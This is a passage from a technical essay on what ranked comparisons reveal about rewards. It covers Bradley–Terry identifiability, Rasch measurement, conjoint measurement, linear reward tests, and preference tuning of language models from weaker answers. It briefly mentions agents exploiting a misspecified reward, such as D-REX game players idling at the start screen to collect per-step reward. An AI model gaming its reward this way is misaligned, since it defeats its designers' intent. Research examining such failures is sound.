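Reward learning has a matching result. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked which rewards remain possible after a judge has compared every pair of runs, or every pair of run fragments, infinitely often. A fragment can be any stretch of a run, including a single step or no steps at all.

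The noisy judge in Theorem 3.8 follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the returns of the two fragments as the scores and an error size that the learner knows. By the theorem, this judge's comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Infinitely many comparisons give the exact choice probability for each pair of fragments, and the learner can invert the formula to get the difference in return. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if the error size is 1 and the judge picks a step over an empty fragment three times out of four, that step has a reward of 1.10.

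Theorem 3.10 covers a judge who never errs. The order of all fragments doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes no comparison. It also doesn't determine the rewards of steps that can never occur. In some environments, it determines everything else. In others, many different reward functions fit the order, though they all rank the possible steps the same way and give zero reward to the same ones.

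Perfect comparisons can sometimes determine distances because the rewards within a fragment are added together. Suppose each shelved cup earns one point, and the judge ranks a fragment with five cups shelved and one broken below an empty fragment, but one with six shelved and one broken above it. A breakage then loses between five and six points, and longer fragments can narrow the range. Euclid compared ratios in a similar way, by checking whether some multiple of one quantity exceeds some multiple of another. Michell regards quantity as having two parts, order and this additive structure. The method doesn't work if a run can earn a reward only once, because there are no sums to compare.

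Theorem 3.11 concerns a perfect judge who sees only whole runs from the start. The judge's ranking of these runs does not determine the unit of reward or the rewards of steps that no run can reach. It also leaves open a change called potential shaping, which gives every situation s a value Φ(s), the same for all starting situations, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Each bonus for arriving in a situation cancels when the robot leaves it, so every run's total shifts by the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, but the theorem gives only a minimum set of changes that the ranking leaves open, and there may be others.

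A judge who makes exactly the right kind of errors is therefore more informative than one who makes none. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on infinite data and on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise do not reveal distances.

It also depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every step's reward shifts two equally long fragments by the same amount, so no comparison between them, noisy or noiseless, can reveal the constant. In a task that deducts one point per step until the robot reaches a goal, adding two points per step makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever. The D-REX players that stayed at the start screen were collecting a small reward per step in the same way.

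### Two curves that part in the tail

Hamilton and colleagues reported that the logistic and normal curves usually fit similarly in practice, which is almost unavoidable when the options are similar in strength. If six options are ranked so that each beats the next 75% of the time, both curves can match all five neighbouring pairs exactly. The table gives each curve's prediction for how often the weaker option of a pair wins.

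| Steps apart | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.04% |

On the logistic curve, the odds multiply by 3 at each step, so after five steps they are 243 to 1, and the weakest option beats the strongest once in 244 contests. On the normal curve, each step is 0.674 standard deviations, so five steps make 3.37, and the weakest option wins about once in 2,700 contests. An observed upset rate of 0.41% corresponds to five steps on the logistic curve and 3.9 on the normal curve.

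If all six options are available, someone can test which curve is right by comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked options directly. A thousand contests should produce about four upsets under one curve and probably none under the other. Even this test is fragile, because a judge who presses the wrong button once in a hundred times will produce more upsets than either curve predicts. For behaviour better than any on record, there are no contests to count, so the distance has to come from the assumed curve.

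### Whether trait scores are interval measurements

Followers of Rasch hold that his model does more than fit data conveniently. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* describes it as the "necessary and sufficient means" of turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Perline, Wright and Wainer made the case for this in 1979, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, by linking the model to a theory that derives intervals from the way two factors jointly order a third. If some increasing transformation turns every success probability into the sum of an ability and an item's easiness, the theory places both on an interval scale, even though abilities cannot be physically combined as weights can.

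Perline and colleagues tried this on the records of 490 released prisoners, using nine yes-or-no items such as history of drug use. They estimated the scores with the Rasch model and again with a program that could choose any increasing transformation. The two sets of person scores correlated at 0.997. This is weaker evidence that the methods agree on distances than it sounds, because there were only eight score levels. The numbers 1 to 8 correlate at 0.99 with their square roots, even though the gap between the top two roots is less than half the gap between the bottom two. Six of the nine items also changed in difficulty between people with low and high scores, contrary to the Rasch model. The analysis left out the eight people with perfect scores because the Rasch model, like Bradley–Terry, has no finite estimate for someone who never fails.

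Michell objects that test builders discard items that fit badly, so a good fit may only reflect this selection. In the 2004 article he also cites cases in which answers to items with an only ordinal structure fit the Rasch model. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), a reply to another critic, concedes that fitting the model does not automatically yield interval measurement but holds that it could in principle.

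Even if the Rasch model fits the data perfectly, the scale is still a choice. Michell rewrites the model with e^θ in place of θ, which turns differences into ratios without changing any probability. Three pupils at 0, 1.10 and 2.20 logits then stand at 1, 3 and 9. The steps between them are equal in logits, but on the new scale the second step is three times the first.

The choice of scale can change conclusions about schools. Suppose two groups of pupils score 10 and 20 on average in one year, and 60 and 75 some years later. The gap has grown from 10 to 15 points. On a logarithmic scale, which keeps the averages in the same order, it has shrunk from 0.69 to 0.22. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, found that replacing the usual methods with ordinal ones changes estimates of how much schools and teachers add to pupils' achievement. He adds that even if a test satisfies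 the model, its intervals may not be the ones educators care about.

Analysts can repeat their calculations on alternative scales. Soland (2017) did this in *Is teacher value added a matter of scale?*, using very mild changes to the test scale. According to *Between ordinal and interval educational score scales*, a talk at Harvard's Applied Statistics Workshop, this practice amounts to treating a scale as something between ordinal and interval. The same check works for a learned reward. An analyst can apply a mild nonlinear increasing function to the returns and see whether a different policy ranks first.

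### Bets and compromises

Knox and colleagues use a bet to prove that even unlimited comparisons do not remove the problem of the erratic policy. A player can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The risky action is worth 0.5 points on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the player should take it only in the first case. A perfect judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the learner cannot work out whether to bet from any number of these comparisons.

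Asking the judge about chances instead of outcomes would help. A judge who accepts the bet when the chance of winning is 50%, but refuses it at 45%, values the prize at between 10 and 12.2 points. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete order of such lotteries over runs determines the returns except for the choice of zero and unit. This provides interval information without any errors.

Knox and colleagues suggest having judges compare the quality of decisions instead. With a prize of 11, betting is the right decision, and the judge ranks it above playing safe even when the player loses. Knox and colleagues prove that such an order identifies the optimal policies, but it requires judges who can recognise the best decision.

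The same difficulty arises without any gambling when one policy has to serve many cases. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that cannot tell certain questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The following values fit their example:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
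| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

C is best overall but comes second on every question. The usual method of training on human preferences in effect gives each strategy two points for each first place and one for each second, so it selects A, with four points to C's three. If C were worth only 0.1 on each question, the rankings would not change, and A would be the right choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any model and any training algorithm that uses only perfect rankings, some set of values makes the result worse than the best available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

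Noise does not always help. Suppose a strategy's value is e^θ instead of θ, so that win rates depend on ratios of values. Multiplying all the values on one question by ten then leaves every win rate on that question unchanged. The learner therefore cannot tell how much the question matters relative to others, which makes the guarantee even weaker.

They suspect that compromise strategies such as C include backtracking, where a language model goes back to check and correct its work, which wastes time on most questions but fixes the answer on a few. On 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and it usually chose the one without. Because both answers were correct, the test left out the questions that a model gets right only by backtracking, and no people took part.

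*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also proves that no algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal feedback alone. In the paper's test of 100 examples tracked during preference training, performance on some of them declined throughout, so the training was improving results on some prompts at the expense of others without any data on how much each mattered. A few numerical judgements can help considerably. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that stays within a constant factor of the best choice if the number of such judgements grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

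### When the order is enough

Distances do not matter if the outcome of every option is certain and the ranking includes every option, because the best option stays best however the scores are changed, as long as their order is kept. Many uses of tests come close to this. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* notes that decisions from test results are often binary or use only a few levels, and a school that admits its top thirty applicants needs only their order.

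Even when the judge is certain, ranking pieces of behaviour instead of whole runs may not show which run is better. A second proof by Knox and colleagues has this form. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a chute, which loses it 10 points, or by two equal flights of stairs. The stairs are better if each flight loses it 4 points, but the chute is better if each flight loses it 6. A judge who compares single steps ranks a flight of stairs above the chute in both cases.

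Reward extrapolation fails to meet the other requirement, since the ranking does not include the behaviour the learner is supposed to discover. In the broken cups example, the ranking established only that each breakage deducts more than half a point. Suppose one unrecorded run shelves twelve cups and breaks three, while another shelves eight and breaks none. The first run is better if a breakage deducts 0.6 points and far worse if it deducts 10. Even the order of the new runs therefore depends on a distance that the old ranking did not determine.

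## What carries a reward past the examples

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each of the four joystick recordings a score. It scores only recordings that have been compared, so a fifth has no score until someone compares it with one of the four. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences among options with several attributes, note that an order alone supports only inferences by transitivity. If the fourth recording beats the third and the third beats the second, then the fourth beats the second, but transitivity can't rank a recording that hasn't been compared.

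A reward model can score a new run because it describes every run by the same features and adds up their contributions. In the cup example, anyone who can count the cups in an unrecorded run can score it. The ranking only has to show what each feature is worth. Whether it can depends on which features vary among the ranked runs and whether their contributions really add up.

### Adding lengths

Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the use of sums with five rods on a desert island. Someone can stand rods side by side to see which is longer, and can join at most two end to end. The results, from longest to shortest, are

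r₁+r₅, r₃+r₄, r₁+r₂, r₅, r₄, r₃, r₂, r₁

Lengths of 10, 91, 92, 93 and 100 fit the order of the single rods but not the order of the joined rods, because r₁ and r₅ together would be shorter than r₃ and r₄ together. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit both orders, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29.

Because lengths add, the observations also determine how some untried pairs of rods compare. Joined together, r₂ and r₄ must be longer than r₁ and r₃, whichever lengths are right. But the observations don't determine whether r₂ and r₃ are longer than r₁ and r₄. Under the first set of lengths, both pairs measure 35, while under the second they measure 33 and 32. To find out, the islander needs many copies of a standard rod, which amount to a ruler.

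### Orders that reveal sums

In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychologists could not measure attributes such as intelligence, because two people's intelligence cannot be joined end to end as lengths can. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed another way to measure such attributes, as the economist Gérard Debreu had done independently in 1960. Luce and Tukey's theory, additive conjoint measurement, requires two factors that together determine how something is ordered.

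Suppose a judge ranks runs of a delivery robot by the parcels it delivers and the collisions it has. If the contributions add up, a run with x parcels and y collisions has the value

V(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

where f and g are unknown. When two runs have the same number of collisions, g cancels. If three parcels beat two when there are no collisions, they must therefore also beat two at any other number of collisions. This condition is single cancellation.

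Double cancellation is a stricter test. Suppose the judge ranks (3 parcels, 1 collision) above (2, 0), and (2, 2) above (1, 1). Then

f(3) + g(1) > f(2) + g(0)

f(2) + g(2) > f(1) + g(1)

Add the two lines and strike out f(2) and g(1), which appear on both sides:

f(3) + g(2) > f(1) + g(0)

The judge must therefore rank three parcels with two collisions above one parcel with none. If the judge disagrees, no choice of f and g can reproduce the rankings. If the judge has not compared those two runs, the sum of f and g predicts which one the judge would rank higher. Three levels of each factor allow one independent test of this kind, four levels allow 16 and five allow 100, so a ranking is unlikely to pass them all by chance.

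Luce and Tukey proved that an order determines f and g, apart from the choice of their zero points and a common unit, if it satisfies cancellation and two technical conditions. Roughly, these conditions are that a change in one factor can always offset a change in the other and that no change is infinitely larger than another.

This does not settle the earlier choice between an erratic policy and a steady one. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that replacing V with e^V turns the sum into a product without changing the order of any two runs.

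Even when values add up, each unit need not be worth the same. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If each garment had a fixed value, the first preference would make a pair of trousers worth more than a jacket, so six pairs would beat three of each. A sum can produce both preferences if later trousers are worth less, for example if the first three pairs are worth 3.5 in total, the next three 0.5 and the three jackets 3. If f can be nonlinear in this way, a ranking of runs with up to five parcels does not determine what a tenth parcel is worth.

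### Predicting difficulty from its parts

Test designers have a model that does assign values beyond the items in the data. The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer set out in 1973, extends the Rasch model by calculating an item's difficulty from the mental operations it requires:

δᵢ = Σₖ qᵢₖ ηₖ + c

Here qᵢₖ counts how often operation k occurs in item i, ηₖ is the difficulty that each occurrence adds, and c sets the zero point of the scale. Winsteps' *LLTM*, a help page for users of Rasch software, describes the simplest version, in which qᵢₖ indicates only whether operation k contributes to item i.

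Suppose a subtraction without borrowing has a difficulty of −1 logit and each borrowing step adds 0.7. A pupil of ability 0 then solves 73% of problems without borrowing, 57% with one step and 40% with two. For three steps, the model predicts a difficulty of 1.1 and a success rate of 25%, even if no pupil has seen such a problem. A linear reward model makes the same calculation, but it multiplies a run's feature totals by reward weights instead of multiplying counts of operations by their difficulties.

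The prediction assumes that the third borrowing step is as hard as the first. Once some pupils have tried the new problems, an analyst can estimate how hard those problems are and compare the estimates with the prediction. The Winsteps software reports this difference for each item. Before that, only the fit on the old items and an understanding of how pupils subtract support the prediction. The model requires items that all fit the Rasch model and a sound, concrete theory of how people solve them, and test designers often find these requirements hard to meet.

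### An exact test for linear rewards

Now suppose that each parcel adds p points to the delivery robot's return and each collision adds c points, where c may be negative. A judge ranks three runs, from worst to best, as A(2, 3), B(4, 2) and C(5, 2), with parcels first and collisions second. Going from A to B changes the totals by (2, −1), and going from B to C changes them by (1, 0). The ranking therefore requires

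2p − c > 0 and p > 0

The comparison of A with C adds no information because it follows from the other two. The ranking is consistent with any positive p and any c below 2p.

A new run D delivers nine parcels with one collision. It differs from C by

(4, −1) = 1 × (2, −1) + 2 × (1, 0)

The lead of D over C is therefore the lead of B over A plus twice the lead of C over B. The judge has confirmed that both leads are positive, so we can conclude without knowing p or c that D beats C under every reward that fits the ranking.

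Run E, with nine parcels and four collisions, fails this test. It has four more parcels and two more collisions than C, and no mix of the two observed improvements adds collisions. Run F, with five parcels and no collisions, also fails. It has the same number of parcels as C and two fewer collisions. Two A-to-B improvements would remove two collisions but also add four parcels. Removing those parcels would mean subtracting C's lead over B four times, and the resulting difference in reward between F and C could be negative. The ranking does not establish that collisions are bad, because the only improvement that reduced collisions also increased the number of parcels delivered.

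The table gives the returns of all six runs under three rewards that fit the ranking.

| Points per parcel, per collision | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −3 | −7 | −2 | −1 | 6 | −3 | 5 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, +1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Only D beats C in every row. Farkas' lemma guarantees that the test is exact. For any list of vectors and one further vector, either the further vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of those on the list, or some set of weights gives every vector on the list a score of at least zero and the further vector a score below zero. So whenever a new run fails the test, some reward fits the whole ranking and places the new run below C.

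The test also shows which comparisons to collect. If the judge ranks C above a run with five parcels and three collisions, then having one fewer collision is an observed improvement, and F passes. E needs a comparison showing that extra parcels can make up for extra collisions. Ranking (3, 3) above (1, 2) is enough, because the difference is (2, 1) and E exceeds C by exactly twice that. Both of these runs are weak, but ranking one above the other certifies E, which is better than any run in the ranking.

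Few runs pass when the reward depends on many features. The twelve ranked games behind each T-REX player give only 11 steps between neighbours in the ranking, and the difference between any other pair is a sum of these steps. If the reward depends on more than 11 independent features, nearly every new run differs from the best one in a way that no combination of the 11 steps can match. The ranking of whole games would therefore have certified very little of the better play that T-REX produced.

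### Preferences that hold under every fit

In their work on decision aids, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008, *Ordinal regression revisited*) call one option necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the stated comparisons, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. D is necessarily preferred to C, while E and F are only possibly preferred to it. Each informative comparison adds necessary preferences and removes some possible ones. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes how software can check each pair for these preferences using linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints.

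Greco and colleagues developed this method because they considered it arbitrary to pick one value function out of many that fit, as earlier methods did. Reward model training also picks one. Suppose a program fits p and c to the three pairs among A, B and C with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from zero. Its first step sets the penalty for a collision at one third of the value of a parcel. As training continues, that fraction shrinks towards zero, because the pair with the smallest lead, B and C, comes to dominate the loss and differs only in parcels. A robot trained on this reward would accept three collisions to deliver one more parcel, though the judge never indicated how many collisions a parcel is worth.

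The method of Greco and colleagues assumes only that the features' contributions add up and that people know whether more of each feature is better or worse, so rewards need not be linear. These assumptions are enough for F to beat C without any ranking. But *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) proves that such a method cannot give credit for values beyond the observed range. In its example, someone choosing an office has compared only offices of 200 and 400 square metres. An office of 450 square metres then counts as one of 400, since the extra space may be worth nothing.

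The same rule applies to parcels. Suppose the judge has made all the comparisons above, including (3, 3) over (1, 2), and a new run delivers seven parcels with three collisions. Under a linear reward it beats C, because two more parcels make up for one more collision. Under an additive reward that may be nonlinear, the learner can count the seven parcels only as five, the most in any ranked run, and five parcels with three collisions lose to C. Run E cannot pass under this reward because no ranked run had more than three collisions, and the penalty for its fourth could be any size. Additivity lets the learner recombine levels it has seen, but the learner needs linearity to value levels beyond them.

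### The D-REX theorems

The guarantee in the main D-REX theorem depends on the fitted reward's largest error in any situation, and the proof shows where this error matters. Brown and colleagues split the optimal policy's lead over the trained policy into

w · (Φ\* − Φ̂) + (total error along the optimal policy's run) − (total error along the trained policy's run)

where Φ\* and Φ̂ are the two policies' feature totals. The theorem assumes that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the first part is at most ε_Φ, the largest difference between the two policies in any one feature total. Brown and colleagues then replace each error total by the worst case over all situations. A tighter version could use only the situations that the two policies visit. But both policies are supposed to outperform the demonstrations, so they are likely to visit situations that nobody recorded, and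 even the tighter version would require an accurate reward there.

A second result in the paper concerns how quickly comparisons narrow down the weights. To remove x% of the candidate rewards, it suffices to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons. For 99% this is 6.6, hence the seven cuts mentioned earlier. The proof assumes that each comparison removes half of the wrong candidates that remain. The first one does so on average. Later ones remove a smaller share, because the survivors resemble the true reward and agree with it more often. With two features, k random cuts leave 1/(k + 1) of the candidates on average. Seven cuts therefore leave one in eight, and leaving only 1% takes 99 cuts.

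The halving assumption is more accurate when there are many features, but then the surviving candidates are less useful. With 100 features, seven random cuts leave just under 1% of the candidates, yet a typical survivor orders a new random pair of runs correctly only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. With two features, far more candidates survive, but a typical one is right about 90% of the time. The share of candidates removed is therefore a poor guide to how well the learner can judge new behaviour.

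Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random comparisons in practice. Rankings of similar runs are far from random. If a hundred recordings of the delivery robot all contain two collisions, every pair with a clear winner gives the same constraint, p > 0, and the weight on collisions is unconstrained. Adding noise, as D-REX does, helps because it produces more varied runs.

The paper also proves that ranking every possible policy leaves at most as much ambiguity as knowing the optimal policy. But that ranking includes the optimal policy, so the result does not apply to a ranking of only weak behaviour.

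### Noisy comparisons and coverage

The parcel test assumes a judge who never errs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward that is linear in d known features. For a language model, the features would be the numbers its network computes just before its last layer.

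Let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. Averaging the products of each difference with itself over all n comparisons gives a table of numbers,

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

which records how much the comparisons varied in each direction. If e is the error in the fitted weights, then, leaving out a small correction, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

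√(eᵀΣe) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n))

Here C is a constant and κ is the slope of the S-shaped curve at the largest possible gap between two options.

The left side does not measure errors in directions where the comparisons never varied. Suppose the two runs differ by one parcel in 99% of comparisons and by one collision in the other 1%. The bound then allows about ten times as much error in the weight on collisions as in the weight on parcels. If no pair differed in collisions, more data would not reduce that error.

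A predictable comparison gives little information about how far apart the two options are, and the slope κ reflects this. It is 1/4 when the options are equal and about 1/150 when they are 5 logits apart. If gaps that large can occur, the bound on the error is 38 times as high, and bringing it back down takes about 1,400 times as many comparisons.

A learner can estimate the weights well on average and still choose behaviour badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four options in which picking the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the learner has. This happens because an option that the data hardly cover can win its only comparison by luck and receive a very high score, which leads the learner to pick it.

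Their remedy is to make the learner pessimistic. It considers all the weights within the error bound, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the problem with four options, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the learner does nearly as well as the optimal policy if the comparisons cover the directions in which that policy's features differ from those of a chosen reference, such as typical behaviour in the data. The same holds for any other policy that the comparisons cover in this way, so the learner at least does nearly as well as the best of those policies.

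Comparisons can cover a policy in this sense without including examples of it. They have to vary in the right features, and weak runs can provide that variation as well as strong ones can. If one new run lies ten times as far from the reference as another in the same direction, its estimated lead and the uncertainty about that lead are both ten times as large. The learner can therefore be equally confident that each run is better than the reference. This holds only because the reward is linear, and the bound does not account for a feature that [is good only up to a point](#).

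Zhu and colleagues also suggest making new comparisons between options whose features differ in the ways past comparisons cover least well. For the delivery robot, that would mean showing the judge pairs of runs with the same number of parcels but different numbers of collisions.

### Neural networks outside their data

A neural network can fit a curved reward, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a common type continues in a straight line beyond its training data. They trained feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, on several curved functions. They then examined the networks' predictions beyond the training data, moving outwards from the origin. Straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those predictions.

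Xu and colleagues proved that in two-layer networks the slope in each direction settles to a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at a distance t from the origin. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and very small training steps, but they saw the same behaviour at other depths, widths and learning rates. The networks failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines, though they can fit all three closely within the range of the data.

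Neural networks can extrapolate a linear function, but only from sufficiently varied data. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network, given enough examples, learns a linear function everywhere if the examples extend from the origin in every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never changed or when some inputs took only positive or only negative values. A linear model needs less variety, because it has a unique fit once the examples vary in every feature. A network can bend, so its slope may be different on the side without data.

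The feeding robot of Tien and colleagues fits this pattern. Almost no recorded run took the spoon past the mouth, and the fitted reward continued its trend there. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The data lack some combinations of features, so the condition for correct extrapolation fails.

These results do not transfer directly to reward models. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on exact numerical values with a squared loss, while reward models learn from comparisons. Their theorems also do not cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

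Networks extrapolated better when their design matched the task. Those built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well if the training data covered a wide enough range. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which apply the same small network to every node of a graph and combine the results. These could find shortest paths in graphs unlike those in training when the designers built the required non-linear steps into the network or its inputs, so that it had to learn only linear steps.

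For the feeding robot, the corresponding change would be to give the reward model the distance from spoon to mouth instead of the signed position. A reward that falls linearly with distance is then correct on both sides of the mouth, even if every recorded spoon came from the front. The designer has to know beforehand that the reward should depend on distance, since the recordings do not show this.

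## Improving a language model with pairs of weaker answers

The feeding robot had to learn its task from scratch, so its fitted reward had to be right wherever the spoon might go. A language model that trains on ranked answers can already write good ones, and may only need to learn which way to change. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the model can learn this from two answers worse than its own. The delta is the difference in quality between the two answers.

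The hypothesis is that some natural pairs of answers can lift a model above the level of the chosen answer when the model is trained to prefer that answer to the rejected one. In these pairs, the chosen answer is better than the rejected one but no better than what the model already writes, so imitating it harms the model or at best does not help. The hypothesis claims only that some such pairs exist, so pairs that fail do not refute it, and the experiments are mostly useful for showing which pairs work.

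Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to raise a language model's probability of giving the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model because it computes the Bradley–Terry loss from the language model's own probabilities.

In the version that Geng's group used, an answer y has the score

r(y) = (β / |y|) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

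where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, π(y) its probability now, |y| its length and β a constant. Because only the difference between the two scores matters, the loss can fall while both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than both.

### Experiments with weaker teachers

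Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked answers from many language models. They removed every answer from models that people rated about as highly as Llama 3.2 3B or higher. (3B means three billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) They then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining answers. Its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it learned to imitate the higher-ranked answer in each pair, but rose to 64.5 when it learned to prefer that answer to the lower-ranked one. The rankings came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than those that wrote the answers.

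A second experiment used no judge. On the same 50,000 prompts, the chosen answers came from the 8B model itself and the rejected ones from the 3B model. Training the 8B model to imitate its own answers lowered its average to 62.7, while training it to prefer them to the 3B model's answers raised the average by only 0.4 points, to 64.3. When the pairs were reversed, so that the model learned to prefer the weaker answers, the average fell to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on the direction of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, not on preference tuning as such, as a simpler test with bold headings also showed.

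The gains were larger in a full-scale test. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for training chatbots. Its preference data contains answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o picks the best ones, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B student, previously trained only by imitation. They replaced the answers with those of two small models and always marked the answer from the larger of the two as better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

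| Preference data | Better teacher | Weaker teacher | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many, up to 72B | Many, up to 72B | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models thus worked as well as data from far stronger models. It also matched the original preference data when used to train another student, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0.

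The averages include some help from a teacher stronger than the student. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 does not show that it can learn from weaker answers. The Llama pair is a cleaner case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because both teachers scored below the student's initial 76.0. They scored 75.7 and 44.4, and the student rose to 81.5.

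The crude rule of choosing the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, the student scored 62.9, slightly less than with the crude rule.

### Which gaps help

To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues trained the student on answers from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

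The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Imitation helped only if the teacher was stronger than the student, and stronger teachers helped more. With preference tuning, the gains stopped growing once the better teacher was about as good as the student. Preference tuning with a 3B model's answers as the chosen ones helped more than imitating the 72B model's answers, but the student had already imitated strong models, so it may have had less to gain from further imitation.

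Training on two of the pairs, which ranked the 72B model's answers above those of the 32B or the 14B model, made the student worse. During this training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

The larger model in a pair can also do worse than the smaller one on qualities that nobody intended to change. On tests of resistance to being tricked into answering harmful requests, the 3B Qwen model scored 57.6 and the 1.5B model scored 71.1. Training on this pair lowered the student's score from 90.1 to 74.7. The gap between the Qwen models can't fully explain this drop, because the larger Llama model resisted better than the smaller one, yet training on the Llama pair also lowered the student's score,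 to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues therefore suspect that the shared prompts are partly responsible.

### Learning from the difference between two teachers

Geng and colleagues also proved that two poor teachers can improve a better student in logistic regression. The student receives a list of numbers x and answers yes with probability σ(θ · x), where θ is its list of weights. The right answer is yes whenever θ\* · x ≥ 0, for some true weights θ\*. The inputs come from a normal distribution with no preferred direction, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones:

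accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Suppose that there are four features and only the first matters, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0, 0). Take these three models:

- Student: (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), accuracy 79.5%
- Better teacher: (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), accuracy 70.5%
- Weaker teacher: (0.28, 0, 0.96, 0), accuracy 59.0%

The student mistakenly relies on the second feature and both teachers on the third.

For each input, training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student's weights in the direction

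v = θ_c − θ_r = (0.32, 0, −0.16, 0)

where θ_c and θ_r are the better and the weaker teacher's weights, scaled to length 1. The first component of v is the difference between the teachers' cosines with the truth, 0.6 − 0.28. It is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate, however poor both teachers are.

After training for a length λ, the student's weights are (0.8 + 0.32λ, 0.6, −0.16λ, 0). Its accuracy is 83.9% at λ = 1, peaks at 87.5% near λ = 5.6, and then declines towards 85.2% with further training.

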